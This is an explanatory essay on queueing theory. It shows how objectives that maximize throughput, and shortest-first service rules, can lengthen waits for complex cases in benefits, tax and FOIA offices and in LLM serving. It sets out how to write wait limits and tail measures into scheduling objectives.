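# Who waits when automated systems maximize throughput, and how to write limits on waiting into AI objectives

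## Queues, averages and the people in them

Queueing theory is the mathematics of waiting lines. It dates from 1909, when Agner Krarup Erlang, an engineer at the Copenhagen telephone exchange, published a model of calls arriving at random. It now covers anything that arrives, possibly waits, receives service and leaves, such as a phone call, a court case or a request to a computer. Some of its results concern how much staff or machinery a given flow of work needs, and others concern which waiting case should go next. Where software makes that choice, somebody has to give it an objective, meaning a quantity to make as large or as small as possible. The number of cases completed is a natural candidate, since it is easy to count and everyone wants more of it. But a system can complete many cases and have a short average wait while a minority of people wait much longer than they would under a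 different rule.

In an invented example, a benefits office completed 1,000 claims a month last year. The 800 simple claims waited 10 days on average and the 200 complex ones waited 60, for an overall average of 20 days. This year new software chooses the order of work, and the office completes 1,200 claims a month: 1,000 simple ones that wait 5 days on average and 200 complex ones that wait 80. Completions are up by a fifth and the average wait has dropped to 17.5 days, but people with complex claims wait 20 days longer than before. These results would meet an objective of more completions and a lower average wait, so the objective would have to be written differently to protect people with complex claims.

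Real offices come close to this, though the published figures rarely show whether the match is exact. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) decided a record number of disability claims, more than two million, in the first eight months of fiscal 2026. The American Legion (2026) repeats the department's figure for the average time to a decision, which fell from 141.5 days to 78.6. In *Faster Decisions, Stronger Outcomes*, a statement to Congress for the Veterans of Foreign Wars, Ryan Gallucci welcomed the improvement but objected to judging every claim against a single threshold of 125 days. Claims arising from military sexual trauma went to specialized teams that lacked the capacity for them, and a separate backlog built up. An average over initial claims also leaves out "higher-level reviews", the second look a veteran can request after a decision. The number of pending reviews has doubled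 since January 2025, according to Katz (2026) in *The VA's Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to 'Egregious' Mistakes*, though some of that rise could simply follow from the department making more decisions. Gallucci also complains that the VA doesn't publish waits by type of claim and stage of processing, which are needed to find out whether the harder claims got slower.

The National Taxpayer Advocate (2026), a watchdog inside the US tax agency, the IRS, reported that the agency processed about 139 million individual returns in the 2026 filing season, most of them automatically and without delay. At the end of that season, more than half a million victims of identity theft had cases pending, and those cases were taking about 20 months to resolve. A year earlier, 387,000 cases were pending and the wait was the same. CBS News' *IRS is creating unconscionable delays for a major issue, watchdog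 says* put the wait at more than 22 months in April 2024, up from 19 earlier that year. The watchdog attributed the delays to the agency moving resources away from the unit that handles these cases, according to the Daily Herald's *IRS must ramp up resources for identity-theft victims, says watchdog*.

### Arrivals, capacity and backlog

A case's service time is the amount of work it needs, and an office's capacity is the amount of work its people or machines can do in a day. Load is the work arriving each day divided by capacity. If 40 cases arrive a day, each needs half an hour, and the office has 25 working hours a day, the load is 20/25, or 0.8. When the load is below 1, the office keeps up in the long run, although lines still form because arrivals bunch together and some cases take longer than expected. When the load is 1 or more, the backlog of unfinished cases grows without limit.

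Throughput, the number of cases completed per unit of time, is a poor guide to the backlog because both can rise at once. This happened in fiscal 2025 with requests under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone ask US federal agencies for records. The Department of Justice's *2025 Annual FOIA Report Summary* (2026) shows that agencies processed 1,635,055 requests, about 9% more than the year before and the most ever. They received 1,707,197, which was 72,142 more than they processed, and the backlog grew by 72,615, or 27%. The two increases needn't match exactly, because the report counts a request as backlogged only once it is past the legal deadline, usually twenty working days. If the agencies were working at full capacity, their load (requests received divided by requests they could process) was about 1.04.

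The wait runs from arrival until service begins, and the response time also includes the service itself. A claim that sits for 80 days and then takes a caseworker two days has a wait of 80 days and a response time of 82. Official figures such as the VA's "days to complete" are response times. The response time matters to someone who needs the money, but the wait is the part that the order of service can change most directly.

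One equation ties these quantities together. John Little proved it in 1961, and it carries his name:

*number waiting = arrival rate × average wait*

If 40 cases arrive a day and the average wait is 15 days, then 600 cases are waiting on average. Any two of these numbers give the third, which helps when a system logs arrivals and the length of the line but nobody has timed the waits. Counting the cases in service as well as those in line gives the average response time instead.

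*Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (Little, 2011) gives a short version of the proof that needs no probability. In it, a line is empty at the start and end of a period of *T* days, *N* cases arrive during that period, and their waits add up to *A* days. The average wait is *A/N* and the arrival rate is *N/T*. The average number in line is *A/T*, because each day that a case waits adds one case to the line for that day. The arrival rate multiplied by the average wait is also *A/T*, so it equals the average number in line.

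That argument doesn't depend on the order of service, so the law holds whatever the order. Little shows that it also holds for each type of case taken alone. But the law doesn't determine how waits are distributed. The line of 600 could mean that everyone waits 15 days, or that nine people in ten wait 5 days and the tenth waits 105.

### Ten waits

Suppose ten people waited the following numbers of days:

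2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 5, 6, 8, 14, 50

The ten waits add up to 100 days, so the mean is 10. Eight of the ten people waited less than the mean, which is typical of waiting times because a wait can't fall below zero but has no firm upper limit. The median, the middle of the list, is 5. Percentiles generalize the median. The 90th percentile is the wait that nine people in ten did not exceed, here 14 days. Statistical packages interpolate percentiles in slightly different ways, which matters for ten cases but hardly at all for ten thousand. The tail is the longest waits, here the 50 and perhaps the 14.

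If the office then finishes each of the first eight cases a day sooner and the slowest case five days later, the mean wait falls to 9.7 days and the median to 4, while the 90th percentile stays at 14. The last person now waits 55 days, but none of the three summaries shows that increase. A higher percentile would show it if there were enough cases to compute one.

Large services also leave a minority of people waiting a long time. The UK passport office processed a record 6.9 million applications in nine months as travel restrictions lifted after Covid-19, and UKAuthority's *NAO highlights digital problems at passport office* reports that 5% of applicants waited at least ten weeks. That was about 360,000 people. In the US, about a quarter of the FOIA requests that agencies class as complex took more than 100 days in fiscal 2025.

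### Who goes next

A service rule decides which waiting case the office takes next. The oldest rule is first come, first served. Grosof and Hurtado-Lange note in *Outperforming Multiserver SRPT at All Loads* (2025) that it is simple to run and that many people regard it as fair. But its average response time is poor, because a five-minute case can get stuck behind a five-day one.

An office that uses priority classes sorts cases into categories and treats each category differently. FOIA offices call this multi-track processing. CSOSA's *FY 2026 FOIA 1st Quarter Report* (2026), from the agency that supervises people on probation and parole in Washington, D.C., describes one track for simple requests, one or more for bulkier and more complex requests, and another for requests that qualify for expedited treatment. Within each track, the office handles requests in the order they arrive, so the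 wait in each track depends on how the office divides its staff among them. The passport office's digital system, by contrast, had no way to give one application priority over another or to link siblings' applications.

A shortest-first rule always takes the case with the least work left. Moving a one-hour case ahead of a ten-hour case delays the long case by an hour and lets the short one finish ten hours sooner, so the average wait falls. With a single server and known job sizes, this rule gives the lowest possible mean response time. With several servers, Grosof and Hurtado-Lange proved that a slightly different rule does better. In certain situations it starts the largest job early, so that it doesn't end up running alone while other servers sit idle. They also cite a gain from reordering outside computing, at an Italian courthouse where judges scheduled each case's hearings in advance,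 gave priority to cases near completion, and cut the average duration by about 12% with no extra judges.

All of that concerns the mean. *SPLIT* (2026), a paper on scheduling large jobs, stresses that shortening the longest response times is a fundamentally different problem that needs different rules.

### Classes and groups

A class is a category that the system uses to order cases. For example, CSOSA's *FY 2026 FOIA 3rd Quarter Report* (2026) uses "complex" for requests placed in a slower track because of the volume or complexity of the records. A group is a set of people who share a characteristic, such as income, language, disability or neighborhood, whether or not the system records it. Service rules act on classes, but concerns about fairness are usually about groups, so the fairness of a rule depends largely on how the two overlap.

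At the benefits office described earlier, simple claims wait 5 days and complex ones 80. If 200 of its 1,200 monthly applicants speak limited English, and half of their claims fall into the complex class compared with a tenth of everyone else's, applicants with limited English wait 42.5 days on average and the others 12.5. The software has no information about language and treats all complex claims alike. If a sixth of each group's claims were complex, both groups would wait 17.5 days on average.

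The tax agency's identity-theft cases may be an example of this overlap. In fiscal 2023, 69% of the taxpayers affected had incomes at or below 250% of the federal poverty level, according to the National Taxpayer Advocate (2025), who concluded that the delays fall disproportionately on vulnerable people. Without the corresponding share among all taxpayers, the percentage doesn't show how far low incomes are overrepresented. The telephone lines are more direct evidence, because one of them is specifically for people who can't pay their tax bill in full. Callers to that line spent an average of 45 minutes on hold in the 2026 season, compared with 14 minutes for IRS callers overall. A long hold also adds to what researchers call administrative burden, the learning, compliance and psychological costs of dealing with an institution.

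### What an objective is

Little observes that some managers want high throughput, others short average waits, and others little unfinished work. His law relates the three but can't be used to decide which to prefer. That choice has consequences even when no software is involved. In past years the IRS set high targets for answering calls on its main telephone lines. To meet them, it assigned so many employees to the phones that they spent over a million hours a year waiting for calls, while the paper cases they also handle piled up. The agency has since lowered the target slightly, and the watchdog says many taxpayers with letters and account problems benefited.

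Automated systems differ in how they use an objective. The simplest use a dispatch rule, a fixed formula that scores each waiting case and takes the one with the best score. Scheduling researchers call this an index policy. First come first served scores cases by arrival time, and shortest first scores them by remaining work. The program contains only the rule, and the objective is whatever led the designers to pick it. Other systems have the objective written into them as a formula and search for the schedule that gives it the best value. Still others use a learned policy, a program (often a neural network) that training has adjusted over many simulated or recorded days until it earns a high score. This training score determines the policy's behavior, including behavior nobody thought about. If the score counts completions, and one complex claim takes as long as eight simple ones, training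 will tend to favor policies that leave complex claims in the line whenever simple ones are available.

A designer who wants to prevent this can build the concern into the objective in two ways. In both, *x* is a policy, *f(x)* is the quantity to minimize (here, the number of claims left undone each month) and *g(x)* is the number of days by which the average wait for complex claims exceeds 60. A weighted sum minimizes *f(x) + w·g(x)*, so one day of excess counts as much as *w* unfinished claims. A constraint minimizes *f(x)* only among policies for which *g(x)* is zero or less. *Position* (2025), a paper arguing for constraints in deep learning, calls solutions that violate a constraint inadmissible, however well they do on the objective.

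In well-behaved (convex) problems, some weight gives the same answer as a constraint, but somebody has to find that weight. In other problems, a weighted sum can miss some of the best trade-offs. *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?* (2026) measured the effect of choosing the wrong weight in software that controls heating and cooling in buildings, where the service requirement was the occupants' comfort. At weights of 10,000 and 100,000, the weighted version came within 0.2% of the constrained one. At 3,000, it produced six times the loss of comfort while using 3% less energy and carbon. At 1,000, it effectively stopped maintaining comfort. The same arithmetic applies to benefits claims, where a few extra completions outweigh long waits if the weight on those waits is too low.

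The invented office could aim to complete as many claims as possible while keeping the average wait for complex claims to 60 days or less. That rules out this year's schedule, with its 80-day wait, whatever its throughput. The limit may also be impossible to meet. If the load stays at 1 or above, no service rule can keep every class within a fixed limit indefinitely, and the office has to add capacity, take in less work or relax the limit. A weighted sum would still produce a schedule in that situation, and the office would have to check the waits to discover that the limit had been exceeded.

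## Work out whom a throughput objective makes wait

The effects of an objective that counts completed cases depend on whether the office can keep up with its work and whether people give up while they wait. If the load is below 1 and nobody gives up, almost every service rule gets the same score, and whoever the rule puts last waits longest. If the load is above 1, serving short cases gives a higher score than serving long ones. If people give up, the highest-scoring rule can be one that lets people with long cases leave unserved. A small office with two kinds of case shows how large each effect can be.

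### An office that keeps up

The office has one caseworker. An average of four simple cases and one complex case arrive each hour. Each simple case takes 6 minutes and each complex case takes 30, so the caseworker has 54 minutes of work per hour, a load of 0.9.

Every case gets done eventually, so in the long run the office completes five cases an hour, the same rate at which they arrive. This is true whether the caseworker goes by arrival time, takes simple cases first or takes complex cases first, as long as they never sit idle while a case is waiting. Queueing theorists call an ordering rule that meets this condition work-conserving.

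Some systems do leave capacity idle, as the IRS did with employees on its phone lines. Some AI services do too. A language model first processes the whole prompt and then produces its answer piece by piece, and the hardware handles many requests together in a batch. *Throughput-Optimal Scheduling Algorithms for LLM Inference and AI Agents* (2025) shows that two widely used systems, FasterTransformer and the basic form of vLLM, run batches that either process prompts or produce answers, while the other kind of work waits. Their backlogs can grow without limit at a load that Orca and Sarathi-Serve, which mix both kinds of work in a batch, can handle. Newer versions of vLLM can mix them too.

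Hardware running a half-full batch is also a borderline case, since it is busy but below capacity. *Efficiency and Cost Alignment in Batched LLM Serving via Resource-Fair Scheduling* (2026) models a machine that gets the most done when every batch is full, and finds a trade-off between throughput and fairness. The order of service can affect throughput in such a system, but not when one caseworker handles one case at a time.

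### The mean wait for each class

A new case has to wait for the case in service to finish and then for the cases ahead of it in line. If cases arrive independently and at random, at a steady average rate (a Poisson process), a new case finds the office, on average, in the same state as at any random moment. The caseworker is busy with a simple case 40% of the time, with 3 minutes left on average, and with a complex case 50% of the time, with 15 minutes left on average. The mean wait for the case in service to finish, *R*, is therefore 0.4 × 3 + 0.5 × 15 = 8.7 minutes.

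Under first come first served, Little's law gives the number of cases ahead in line as *λW*, where *λ* is the arrival rate and *W* the mean wait. Each of them needs *E[S]*, the mean service time, so together they add *λE[S]W* to the wait. Since *λE[S]* is the load, *ρ*, this means *W = R + ρW*. Solving for *W* gives the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, which Felix Pollaczek published in 1930:

*W = R / (1 − ρ)*, where *R = λE[S²] / 2*

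*E[S²]* is the average of the squared service times. In the example, *W* is 8.7/0.1, or 87 minutes, for both simple and complex cases.

The division by 1 − *ρ* makes waits very sensitive to load when the load is high. If a ninth fewer cases of each kind arrived, the load would be 0.8 and everyone would wait 39 minutes. The square gives long cases a large influence, so complex cases account for 7.5 of the 8.7 minutes in *R* even though they are a fifth of arrivals. *How to Schedule Near-Optimally under Real-World Constraints* (2021) compares a workload of moderately varied job sizes with a highly varied one. In the highly varied workload, the mean response time is higher under first come first served but slightly lower under a shortest-first rule.

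The formula requires Poisson arrivals, one server, a load below 1, and service times that are independent of each other and of the arrivals. It also requires that nobody leaves before being served, that the server finishes each case it starts, and that the order of service does not depend on how long cases take.

Now let simple cases go ahead of complex ones, without interrupting a case already in service. Alan Cobham published the formulas for such priorities in 1954. A simple case waits for the case in service and for the simple cases already in line, so its mean wait satisfies *W₁ = R + ρ₁W₁*, where *ρ₁* is the load from simple cases. A complex case also waits for the complex cases already in line and for every simple case that arrives during its own wait. Solving for both waits gives

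*W₁ = R / (1 − ρ₁)*

*W₂ = R / ((1 − ρ₁)(1 − ρ))*

Simple cases now wait 8.7/0.6 = 14.5 minutes on average, and complex cases wait 8.7/(0.6 × 0.1) = 145 minutes. The overall mean wait falls from 87 minutes to 40.6, but people with complex cases wait 58 minutes longer than before. Throughput is still five cases an hour. Cobham's formulas need the same assumptions as the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, except that the order of service may now depend on the class of case.

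Measuring throughput over a short period can make the new rule look more productive than it is. The number of cases completed in a month equals the number that arrived minus the growth of the backlog, so a rule that keeps fewer people waiting produces a few extra completions only once, when it takes effect. In this office the line shrinks from 7.25 cases to about 3.4, which means about four extra completions in total. A manager who compares the weeks before and after the change could mistake this for a lasting gain. Training a policy on short simulated days could reward this one-time gain again in each simulated day.

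### What reordering can't change

The order of service doesn't change how much work is waiting. An hour of the caseworker's time removes an hour of work from the office, whichever case it goes to. The average number of simple cases in line is *λ₁W₁*, and each stands for 6 minutes of work, so the simple cases in line hold *ρ₁W₁* of work. The same goes for complex cases. This leads to the conservation law that Leonard Kleinrock published in 1965:

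*ρ₁W₁ + ρ₂W₂ = constant*

First come first served gives 0.9 × 87 = 78.3, and priority to simple cases gives 0.4 × 14.5 + 0.5 × 145 = 78.3. The law holds for any number of classes, as long as the server is never idle while cases wait and never interrupts a case, nobody leaves before being served, and the order within a class doesn't depend on how long individual cases take.

So cutting the mean wait for simple cases by one minute adds 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 minutes to the mean wait for complex ones. The overall mean still falls because there are four simple cases for every complex one. In an average hour, the four simple cases that arrive wait 290 minutes less in total, and the complex one waits 58 minutes longer.

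Serving complex cases first instead would give them a mean wait of 17.4 minutes and simple cases 174 minutes, with an overall mean of about 143. Rules that mix the two orders can produce any combination of mean waits in between. Federgruen and Groenevelt (1988) treat the design of a priority system as a choice among such combinations. In some systems the designer weighs the economic consequences of delay for each class, and in others the aim is equitable access. The conservation law determines how much longer one class must wait if the other's wait is shortened. Throughput is the same for every combination, so a throughput objective leaves the choice to whoever wrote the service rule, or to chance.

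### Why short cases go first

Managers usually want a low average wait as well as many completions. Minimizing the average wait alone would put complex cases last, because moving a short case ahead of a long one saves the short case more waiting than it adds to the long one.

If an hour of waiting costs more in some cases than in others, the best order depends on that cost as well as on service time. Let *c* be the cost per hour of waiting for a class and *μ* the number of its cases that the server could complete in an hour. Serving a case of class 1 just before one of class 2 makes the second wait *1/μ₁* hours, at a cost of *c₂/μ₁*, and the opposite order costs *c₁/μ₂*. The *cμ* rule therefore puts the class with the larger product, *c* × *μ*, first. This minimizes the long-run average cost of waiting if that cost rises in proportion to time and the server doesn't interrupt cases. If the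 server can interrupt them, the standard result requires exponentially distributed service times, which means that the time already spent on a case gives no information about how much more it needs.

In the example, *μ* is 10 for simple cases and 2 for complex ones. Counting everyone's time equally therefore puts simple cases first, and complex cases go first only if an hour of their waiting has more than five times the weight. At a ratio of 4.9, the rule that minimizes total weighted waiting gives complex cases a mean wait of 145 minutes, and at 5.1 it gives them 17.4 minutes. At exactly 5, the conservation law makes the total the same for every order. Adjusting this weight therefore can't produce a wait of about an hour for complex cases, though a limit on the wait could.

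Shortest-remaining-processing-time (SRPT) is the shortest-first rule with interruptions. If a case arrives that needs less time than the current one has left, the server switches to it. Suppose some other rule spends time on case A while case B has less work left. If the time that rule gives the two cases from then on is instead used to finish B before returning to A, the later of the two finishes at the same time as before, the earlier finishes sooner, and no other case is affected. Repeating such swaps leads to SRPT.

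Schrage proved in 1968 that shortest remaining processing time (SRPT) minimizes the number of customers in a single-server system over all work-conserving rules (Jelenković, Kang and Tan 2007, *Heavy-Tailed Limits for Medium Size Jobs and Comparison Scheduling*). By Little's law, it therefore also gives the lowest mean response time. Wierman (2007), in *Scheduling for Today's Computer Systems*, stresses that this holds for any sequence of arrivals and job sizes, not only for Poisson arrivals. SRPT improves greatly on first come first served when the load is high and job lengths vary a lot. It gains little at low load, when there are few jobs to reorder, and nothing if all jobs have the same length.

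### More work than the office can do

Suppose that 6 simple and 1.2 complex cases now arrive per hour. Each kind adds 36 minutes of work per hour, so the load is 1.2 and the office falls behind by 12 minutes of work every hour. No service rule can prevent this, but the rule now affects how many cases the office completes, because in an hour the office can finish either ten simple cases or two complex ones.

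Under first come first served, the office completes both kinds in proportion to their arrivals, which comes to 5 simple cases and 1 complex case an hour, or 6.0 in total. If simple cases go first, the caseworker completes all 6 of them each hour and spends the remaining 24 minutes on complex ones, finishing 0.8 of a case, for a total of 6.8. No rule can do better in the long run, because each additional complex case would mean completing five fewer simple ones.

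After a 40-hour week that starts with no backlog, an office that works first come first served has about 40 simple and 8 complex cases unfinished. An office that takes simple cases first has about 16 unfinished, nearly all complex. On a dashboard, the simple-first office has 13% more completions and a third as many unfinished cases, but both offices have 8 hours of work left. If the overload continues, a complex case that arrives at the end of the week waits about 20 working hours under simple-first and 8 under first come first served. A simple case waits about 20 minutes under simple-first and 8 hours under first come first served.

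Complex cases also fare worse as simple ones become more common. When 10 simple cases arrive each hour, they take all of the caseworker's time and complex cases never start, which schedulers call starvation. If case lengths vary continuously and the overload lasts, a shortest-first rule completes cases up to some length and starves the longer ones.

The same risk arises in the queues inside AI services, where a request for a long answer can keep losing its place to shorter ones. *Beyond Prediction* (2026) warns that shortest-first rules may starve these long requests. The rules give the best mean wait but no guarantees for the longest waits. One earlier scheduler, LTR, comes with a measure of each request's maximum waiting time so that its designers can detect starvation.

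An objective could instead count the standard hours of work completed, with 0.1 hours for a simple case and 0.5 for a complex one. Both rules would then score one standard hour per hour worked, which would remove the incentive to postpone complex cases. But an office could still postpone them without losing any points.

### When people give up

In many lines the backlog doesn't grow forever, because people hang up, withdraw or stop responding. The service rule then affects who gets served at all.

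Dong and Ibrahim (2021), in *On the SRPT Scheduling Discipline in Many-Server Queues with Impatient Customers*, analyzed SRPT in an overloaded system with many servers, where each customer leaves after a random time if service hasn't begun. They proved that as the system grows, SRPT behaves like a rule that gives priority to customers whose service time is below a threshold. Those customers don't wait, and the rest eventually leave without service. They also proved that SRPT maximizes throughput in this limit.

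So the rule that does best on a throughput objective makes people with the longest cases wait until some of them give up. Suppose the overloaded office in the earlier example is much larger, and people's patience doesn't depend on which kind of case they have. Under first come first served, a sixth of the people with simple cases and a sixth of those with complex cases leave unserved. Under simple-first, hardly anyone with a simple case leaves, but a third of those with complex cases do. Simple-first serves more people in total, so throughput is higher, and the backlog may look stable.

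People can also give up when the load is below 1. Throughput then falls below the arrival rate, and the choice of rule can affect it even without an overload. The best rule depends on how patience varies. If people with simple cases gave up after ten minutes and people with complex cases would wait all week, putting simple cases first would lose fewer people. If people with complex cases couldn't stay on the line, the same rule would lose more of them. A count of completions doesn't distinguish between someone who left because their question was answered elsewhere and someone who went without a benefit.

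Work can also go to waste when people leave after service has begun. Wierman cites a measurement in which 20% of network traffic belonged to transfers that users had aborted. Similarly, if a caseworker sets aside a half-finished claim to work on shorter ones and the applicant stops responding, the hours already spent on the claim are wasted.

### The defense of shortest first

There is good evidence from computer systems that a shortest-first rule can leave long cases almost no slower. In *Size-based Scheduling to Improve Web Performance*, Harchol-Balter, Schroeder and colleagues changed the order in which a web server sent out files. A server usually takes turns among all open requests, sending a little of each. Theirs gave priority to requests with little left to send, using six priority levels to approximate SRPT (shortest remaining processing time). Five machines replayed requests from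 a recorded log of web traffic. On a local network at higher loads, the mean response time fell by a factor of 3 to 8, and only the largest request became slower, by a factor of 1.2. When the researchers made the network lose up to 10% of its packets, that request became slower by a factor of 1.5.

Their explanation is that web file sizes are heavy-tailed, meaning here that the very largest files, a tiny fraction of the total, make up more than half of the load. Under SRPT, a large file outside that fraction competes with less than half of the load, rather than with all of it as when the server takes turns. The very largest file has to wait for a quiet moment, but as the server sends it, its remaining size shrinks and its priority rises. This works as long as the load isn't too close to 1. The researchers also set the lowest priority level to contain about the largest 0.5–1% of requests,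 because they considered this necessary to keep those requests from starving.

In *Analysis of SRPT Scheduling* (2001), Bansal and Harchol-Balter compared SRPT mathematically with processor sharing for one server with Poisson arrivals. Processor sharing is an idealized form of taking turns in which the server divides its capacity equally among all jobs present. It is a common standard of fairness because it gives jobs of every size the same expected slowdown, meaning response time divided by job size. For heavy-tailed sizes, they found the unfairness of SRPT to be "surprisingly small". Harchol-Balter's textbook chapter *Scheduling* (2013) includes a proof of what it calls the All-Can-Win theorem. Under this theorem, if the load is below one half, jobs of every size have a mean response time at least as short under SRPT as under processor sharing, even if sizes aren't heavy-tailed.

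Wierman and Harchol-Balter (2003), in *Classifying scheduling policies with respect to unfairness in an M/GI/1*, sorted service rules by whether they give any size of job a worse mean slowdown than processor sharing does. Some rules never do, some do only at certain loads and for certain mixes of job sizes, and some always do. SRPT is in the second group. Jelenković and colleagues add that when job sizes are heavy-tailed, SRPT shortens the waits of medium-sized jobs without lengthening those of larger ones.

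### Which of these conditions hold in an office

The comparison with processor sharing matters because few offices work that way. A caseworker who split each hour equally among all open files would finish complex cases very late. The table below gives mean response times in minutes for the example at a load of 0.9. Throughput is five an hour in every row.

| Rule | Simple | Complex | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
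| Processor sharing | 60 | 300 | 108 |
| First come first served | 93 | 117 | 97.8 |
| Simple first, no interruptions | 20.5 | 175 | 51.4 |
| SRPT | 8.5 | 191 | 45 |

Both classes finish sooner under SRPT than under processor sharing, even at this high load. But complex cases take 74 minutes longer under SRPT than under first come first served, which is the relevant comparison for an office that now takes cases in order of arrival. By the slowdown measure, first come first served is unfair to simple cases, which take 15.5 times as long as the work they need, compared with 3.9 times for complex ones. An office could accept that as a reason to favor simple cases, or hold that people who arrive together should wait equally long.

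Dell'Amico, Carra and Michiardi (2014) describe in *PSBS* a way to speed up some jobs without delaying any. The scheduler simulates a reference rule, then runs the jobs one at a time in the order in which they would have finished under that rule. They proved that no job finishes later than it would have under the reference rule. For example, if a 6-minute and a 30-minute job arrive together, processor sharing, which divides time equally between them, finishes them after 12 and 36 minutes, and the new rule finishes them after 6 and 36. But if the reference rule is first come, first served, the method changes nothing, because the jobs would have finished in order of arrival anyway. The speedup comes from no longer dividing time among many jobs, so an office that handles one case at a time already has it.

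Case lengths in an office may also be less skewed than web files. In the example, complex cases are a fifth of all cases and 56% of the work, so a large minority of people are at the back of the line. A records office with a few enormous requests would be more like the web server. High loads are also common in offices, and the estimated load of 1.04 for FOIA requests is far outside the range that the All-Can-Win theorem covers.

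SRPT also assumes that interrupting a job adds no work. A server can stop sending a file and resume at the same byte, but a caseworker who returns to a complex claim has to reread it, and its evidence may be out of date. *The Case for SRPT Scheduling in Web Servers* (Harchol-Balter, Crovella and Park, 1998) lists the overhead of interruptions among the reasons computer systems rarely used SRPT, along with the fear of starvation and the difficulty that systems often don't know how large a job is.

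Offices usually have to estimate the length of a case. *Uniform Bounds for Scheduling with Job Size Estimates* (2021) gives a guarantee for a version of SRPT adapted to estimates. If every estimate is between half and twice the true size, the mean response time is at most four times what SRPT would achieve with exact sizes. The guarantee covers only the mean, and errors affect individual cases unevenly. Dell'Amico and colleagues show that under SRPT, overestimating a job delays only that job, because shorter ones keep passing it. An underestimated job can delay all the others, because its estimated remaining work reaches zero before it is done and no new arrival can then interrupt it. An office would probably notice an underestimate sooner, because it delays many people at once. If the software labels someone's simple claim complex, that person waits longer and may never find out why.

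Several caseworkers help somewhat. Wierman observes that even without priority, short jobs can get past a single large one by using the other servers. With several servers, SRPT is no longer the best rule for mean response time, and Grosof and Hurtado-Lange found a better one.

The web server results are also about requests, and one person makes many of them. Someone who waits a little longer for a large file has usually saved time on dozens of small ones. A person applying for a disability benefit may have only one claim, and if it is complex, the time saved on simple claims goes to other people.

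## Look at the tail, for each class separately

When simple cases go first, people with complex cases wait 145 minutes on average, but some wait much longer. The mean doesn't show how much longer, and even a high percentile may not.

Suppose 95% of people wait 10 minutes in each of two systems. The other 5% wait 20 minutes in system A and 300 minutes in system B. The 95th percentile is 10 minutes in both. The mean is 10.5 minutes in A and 24.5 minutes in B, though nobody in B waits close to 24.5 minutes. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, is the average wait among the worst-off share of cases. For the worst-off 5%, it is 20 minutes in A and 300 minutes in B.

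To calculate it for a share *q*, find the wait *c* that a share 1 − *q* of people don't exceed. Then

*CVaR = c + E[(W − c)⁺] / q*

where *(W − c)⁺* is the part of a wait beyond *c*, or zero if the wait is shorter. For system B this gives 10 + (0.05 × 290)/0.05 = 300. The formula also works when the cutoff falls inside a group. If only 4% of people in system B waited 300 minutes and everyone else waited 10, CVaR would be 242 minutes, while the 95th percentile would still be 10. If 6% waited 300 minutes, both measures would be 300.

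The difference matters once someone turns the measure into a target. An office with a 95th-percentile target can let its slowest 5% of cases wait another month without hurting its result, and can improve that result by spending the time on other cases. Under a CVaR target, every extra day in those slowest cases worsens the result. In the earlier example of ten waits, adding five days to the slowest case left the 90th percentile unchanged but would have raised CVaR for the worst-off tenth from 50 to 55 days. The drawback of CVaR is noise. If an office closes 1,000 cases a month, the worst-off 5% are 50 cases, and one file that goes missing for a year adds about a week to their average.

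### Heavy and light tails

The best service rule for the longest response times depends on how case sizes vary. Sizes are light-tailed if the share of cases above a given size falls at least exponentially as that size increases. If the share falls exactly exponentially and 1% of cases take more than an hour, 0.01% take more than two hours and one in 100 million takes more than four. Sizes are heavy-tailed if the share falls more slowly than exponentially. *SPLIT* uses a common kind of heavy tail in which, for large sizes, doubling the size divides the share above it by about 2^*α*. With *α* = 1.5, each doubling divides the share by about 2.8, so if 1% of cases take more than an hour, 0.35% take more than two hours and 0.125% take more than four.

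Queueing theorists compare rules by the probability that a response time exceeds *t*, as *t* grows to infinity. They call a rule weakly tail-optimal if this probability stays within a constant factor of what any other rule achieves, and strongly tail-optimal if the factor is 1. They study this limit partly because minimizing the probability for one fixed *t* seems intractable. Because the definitions cover only the limit, a tail-optimal rule can still do worse than another at the 99th percentile.

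With one server and heavy-tailed sizes, SRPT is strongly tail-optimal. A very large job of size *S* takes about *S*/(1 − *ρ*), because smaller jobs use a share *ρ* of the server while the large job is in the system. Almost all extreme response times therefore belong to very large jobs. Under first come first served, every job behind a very large one waits for it too. With *α* = 1.5, doubling *t* divides the share of response times above *t* by only 1.4 under first come first served, compared with 2.8 under SRPT.

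The order reverses when job sizes are light-tailed, and *Strongly Tail-Optimal Scheduling in the Light-Tailed M/G/1* (Yu and Scully, 2024) explains why. Under first come first served, a job's response time is the work it finds on arrival plus its own size, so later arrivals can't lengthen it. Under SRPT, shorter jobs keep arriving and overtaking a long one. When no single job is big enough to hold up the others for very long, being overtaken is the greater risk. For these sizes, first come first served is weakly tail-optimal and SRPT has the worst rate of decay. *SPLIT* cites a proof that no rule can be even weakly tail-optimal for both heavy-tailed and light-tailed sizes.

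The one-caseworker office is light-tailed, since no case takes more than 30 minutes. At its load of 0.9, the standard approximation for long waits gives 7.4% of people waiting more than four hours under first come first served, and 4.1% under simple-first. By the same approximation, simple-first does worse for waits beyond about six hours and twenty minutes. It leaves 0.9% of people waiting more than eight hours, almost all of them with complex cases, compared with 0.6% under first come first served.

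Yu and Scully's own rule, *γ*-Boost, is a compromise. It serves jobs in order of arrival but treats each job of size *s* as if it had arrived earlier by

*b(s) = (1/γ) log[1 / (1 − e^(−γs))]*

This head start is larger for shorter jobs. The constant *γ* is the rate at which long response times become rarer under first come first served, and in the office it is about 0.0104 per minute. This gives a simple case a head start of about 268 minutes and a complex case about 126, so a simple case can overtake a complex one only if it arrives no more than 142 minutes after it. Yu and Scully proved that *γ*-Boost is strongly tail-optimal for one server and light-tailed job sizes. When sizes vary moderately, it makes extreme response times up to 50% less likely than first come first served does. They also analyzed a version for schedulers that know only a job's label, such as "simple" or "complex".

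An office may not know whether its case sizes are heavy-tailed or light-tailed. A few enormous records requests would suggest a heavy tail, while a standard interview with a fixed time slot would suggest a light one. If sizes are heavy-tailed, it also matters whether caseworkers can set aside an unfinished case. *SPLIT* cites a 1988 proof that no rule can prevent large delays from building up with such sizes if the server always finishes one job before starting another.

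### Reserving capacity for large jobs

With several servers, strict priority for short jobs is no longer strongly tail-optimal, even when job sizes are heavy-tailed. The first strongly tail-optimal rule for this setting, presented in *SPLIT*, reserves some capacity for large jobs.

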